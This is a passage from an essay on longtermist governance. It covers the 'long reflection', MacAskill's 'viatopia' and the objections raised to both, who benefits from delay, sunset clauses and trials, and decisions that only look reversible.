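In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is worth pursuing, and only then try to achieve it. He and MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection. In an interview that Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars. He thought this a tiny delay for a species that might last billions of years. Others have suggested anything from a few centuries to a million years.

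Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks a long reflection would require a world government that stifled change. Many small choices by different people push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, even if nobody settles another star. A government that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, possibly forever.

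One reply collected in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* sensibly suggests narrowing the ban to changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allowing those that are only very hard to reverse. Another reply answers that if a change counts as reversible however hard it is to undo, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible, so the narrower ban might forbid almost nothing. But Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His argument against freezing a whole society for centuries is strong, but it is much weaker against postponing a few specific acts, such as claiming other star systems.

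Stocker objects that people might have to make some of the decisions they were supposed to postpone early. They might need a global government to end the risk of nuclear war, and they might alter their own minds to reason better. The agreement to wait could also break down. If a group thinks that someone will probably break it and settle space early, the group has less reason to keep waiting, so each expected defection makes others more likely.

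Even a stable reflection might go badly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that halting economic growth would make people worse at thinking. If people can get richer only at someone else's expense, they put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to show that they deserve more. They might also lose the habit of checking ideas against the world, which engineering and commerce teach. MacAskill hoped that free migration would provide a check, because people would move to better societies. But he also suggested that rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous. A popular country at its limit would have to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

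A long reflection might not ban growth, but Goldstein and Salib think a ban would be hard to avoid, because an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and society would change radically along the way. They add that if reflection only means what free societies already do, it is unclear what its supporters are proposing.

MacAskill now thinks that advanced AI could do so much thinking that a period of reflection might not last long in calendar time. That would shorten the pause and weaken the incentive to break it. But it would leave people with a machine's conclusions, which they might find bizarre. Goldstein and Salib point out that forcing people to obey these conclusions would be illiberal, while having the machine try to persuade them may have little effect. *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that more thinking is the main thing people lack.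 It argues that people themselves need correcting before they can safely build or oversee powerful AI, and that sincere help with thinking wouldn't be enough.

### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general idea, viatopia, which is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society can work toward viatopia before it knows what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that an education will help. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

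MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopians describe an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations, and today's would probably look no better. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, for example on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

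He offers a provisional list of what a viatopia might have. Some items, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe, are useful for almost any goal. Others help a society choose its direction. They include keeping a wide range of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win, and making these arrangements stable.

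Several people who replied to MacAskill's essay questioned how much viatopia improves on its rivals. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. The comparison with education partly answers him, since parents agree more about literacy than about careers. Another participant pointed out that people who fix problems piecemeal also want wealth and safety, and asked where the two approaches would recommend different actions. The essay doesn't settle its own example, because curing diseases sooner and reducing risk both appear attractive on its list, which has no weights.

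Maximising the chance of viatopia, as MacAskill precisely defines it, can also mean choosing a strategy with a lower expected value. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Goldstein and Salib imagine that a small, well-meaning group could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. Alternatively, people could keep markets and democracy and be certain of 45 per cent. If a failed coup yields nothing, the coup's expected value is only 10 per cent, but it is the only strategy with any chance of reaching viatopia. MacAskill could reply that he has defined a destination and hasn't told anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it. That answers the objection, but people then need another rule for choosing between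 strategies.

The list is less neutral than it looks. MacAskill modelled it on John Rawls's "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want. Thomas Nagel argued in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that such goods don't serve all ways of life equally. Money and free choice of occupation help someone with a personal plan more than someone whose ideal is a close community with shared duties. Similarly, technological capability is of little use to people who want to leave nature alone, and may threaten what they value.

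Wei Dai, who also replied, pointed out that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. Whoever designs the debate has to use some standard, such as consistency, evidence, scripture or the judgment of elders. Stability also conflicts with keeping options open, because a structure that people can't easily overturn closes off futures that require overturning it. No waystation could suit everybody, but whoever specifies one can at least say which values it contains and ask the people it suits least whether they could live with it for a while.

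### Who gains from delay

Delay leaves existing arrangements in place, and so tends to favour the people who already benefit from them. The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that clause before then. Delegates who disagreed about slavery had postponed the question. Slave traders kept their business for twenty years and brought in tens of thousands more people, who had no say in the postponement.

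*Better Futures* suggests that political leaders would probably want to slow down explosive technological change, because people in power don't want to risk their position in a new world order. It presents this as a reason for hope, but it is also a reason for suspicion, since the leaders controlling the slowdown would have the most to lose when it ended. Mathers noticed that the viatopia essay doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power, though *Better Futures* treats concentrated power as a central concern.

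An average can hide this problem. The earlier calculation put the loss from waiting at 10, which could mean that everyone loses 10, or that a tenth of the people lose 100 and the rest lose nothing. The mosquito case is closer to the second, because malaria kills some children but not most. Officials in the capital may find a delay easy to accept because the children at risk are not their own. A ministry that waits should therefore ask the families at risk how long a delay they would accept, and pay for their nets and drugs in the meantime.

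### Devices for revising a decision

Legislators have long used sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless they renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years, because he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would have died by then, and he believed the dead had no right to bind the living. James Madison replied that a government which kept expiring would lose people's respect, and that property would lose its value as each deadline approached.

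*Better Futures* recommends such clauses for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, including the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. It cites the success of Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join a US-led project because the first terms were temporary. One drawback is that countries may devote a lot of resources to competing for influence before each renewal.

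A sunset clause can also fail because renewal becomes routine. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A clause works better if it requires evidence as well as a vote, such as a report on the law's effects written by someone who doesn't depend on the law.

The default also decides who holds a veto. Hanson feared that a few people could extend a long reflection forever, because ending it would take a consensus. If it lapsed unless a large majority renewed it, a few people could end it by voting against renewal, but they could not extend it alone. Amendment rules involve the same choice. Changing the US Constitution takes the agreement of three quarters of the states, so the 13 smallest, with under 5 per cent of the population, could block an amendment. This protects people against a passing majority, but it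 also makes old mistakes just as hard to correct.

Trials let people learn from experience before they commit. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city for the first seven months of 2006, then stopped and held a vote that September. Traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial. Polls beforehand had shown most residents against the charge, but a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. A majority voted against it in the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes, so the choice of constituency mattered here too.

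Some acts call for limits because nobody can try them out first. For space, *Better Futures* suggests temporary rules that might apply only once an economy there reached 1 per cent the size of Earth's, or a clause that nobody may claim anything beyond the solar system without international agreement. Goldstein and Salib are wary of such limits. They would hand out property rights, even to whoever gets there first, and let trade move resources to those who can use them best. They note that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate markets. But owners are paid for what they sell, so trade may change who uses a galaxy without doing much for people who started with nothing to offer.

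### Decisions that only look reversible

Being able to switch off a technology often doesn't mean being able to reverse its effects. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who helped to develop gene drives, suggested that researchers could overwrite an unwanted drive by releasing a second one. But they acknowledged that the second drive wouldn't necessarily repair ecological changes that had already happened, and would leave some engineered genes behind.

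A specifier can ask what state a reversal would leave the world in, how long it would take and who would pay for it. She should then ask who would have the power to order the reversal, and whether the original decision would give anyone a reason to block it. For example, a ministry that spends ten years training staff and signing contracts for a release creates a group of people whose jobs depend on continuing it.

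Hardest to detect are decisions that change what the people in charge of reversing them want. Suppose the ministry runs a trial of one candidate that costs 5. A review afterwards is right 80 per cent of the time and goes against the trial half the time, and undoing the trial then costs 6. The trial is worth

80 − 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 72

which is slightly better than waiting. But if the trial makes people approve of whatever they have got used to, they will keep it whether or not it was right, and it is worth only 45. A chance of more than about 7 per cent that this will happen is enough to make waiting the better choice.

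The ministry can't rule this out by asking people whether they are content. It can write down beforehand, with the villagers, what would count as failure. It can keep some distant villages out of the trial and include their people in the review. It can also stop the trial for a while before the vote, as Stockholm did, so that people compare the two conditions while both are fresh in their memory. If a programme's managers can never risk suspending it, even for a month, they probably could not end it.

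Waiting also changes people. A reply to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* observes that many people form their deepest commitments in response to something desperately wrong in the world. Fewer people might form such commitments in a society that had dealt with its emergencies before it began to reflect. The villages that wait for more evidence will also change, because children there will grow up with malaria, and some will come to think of it as normal.
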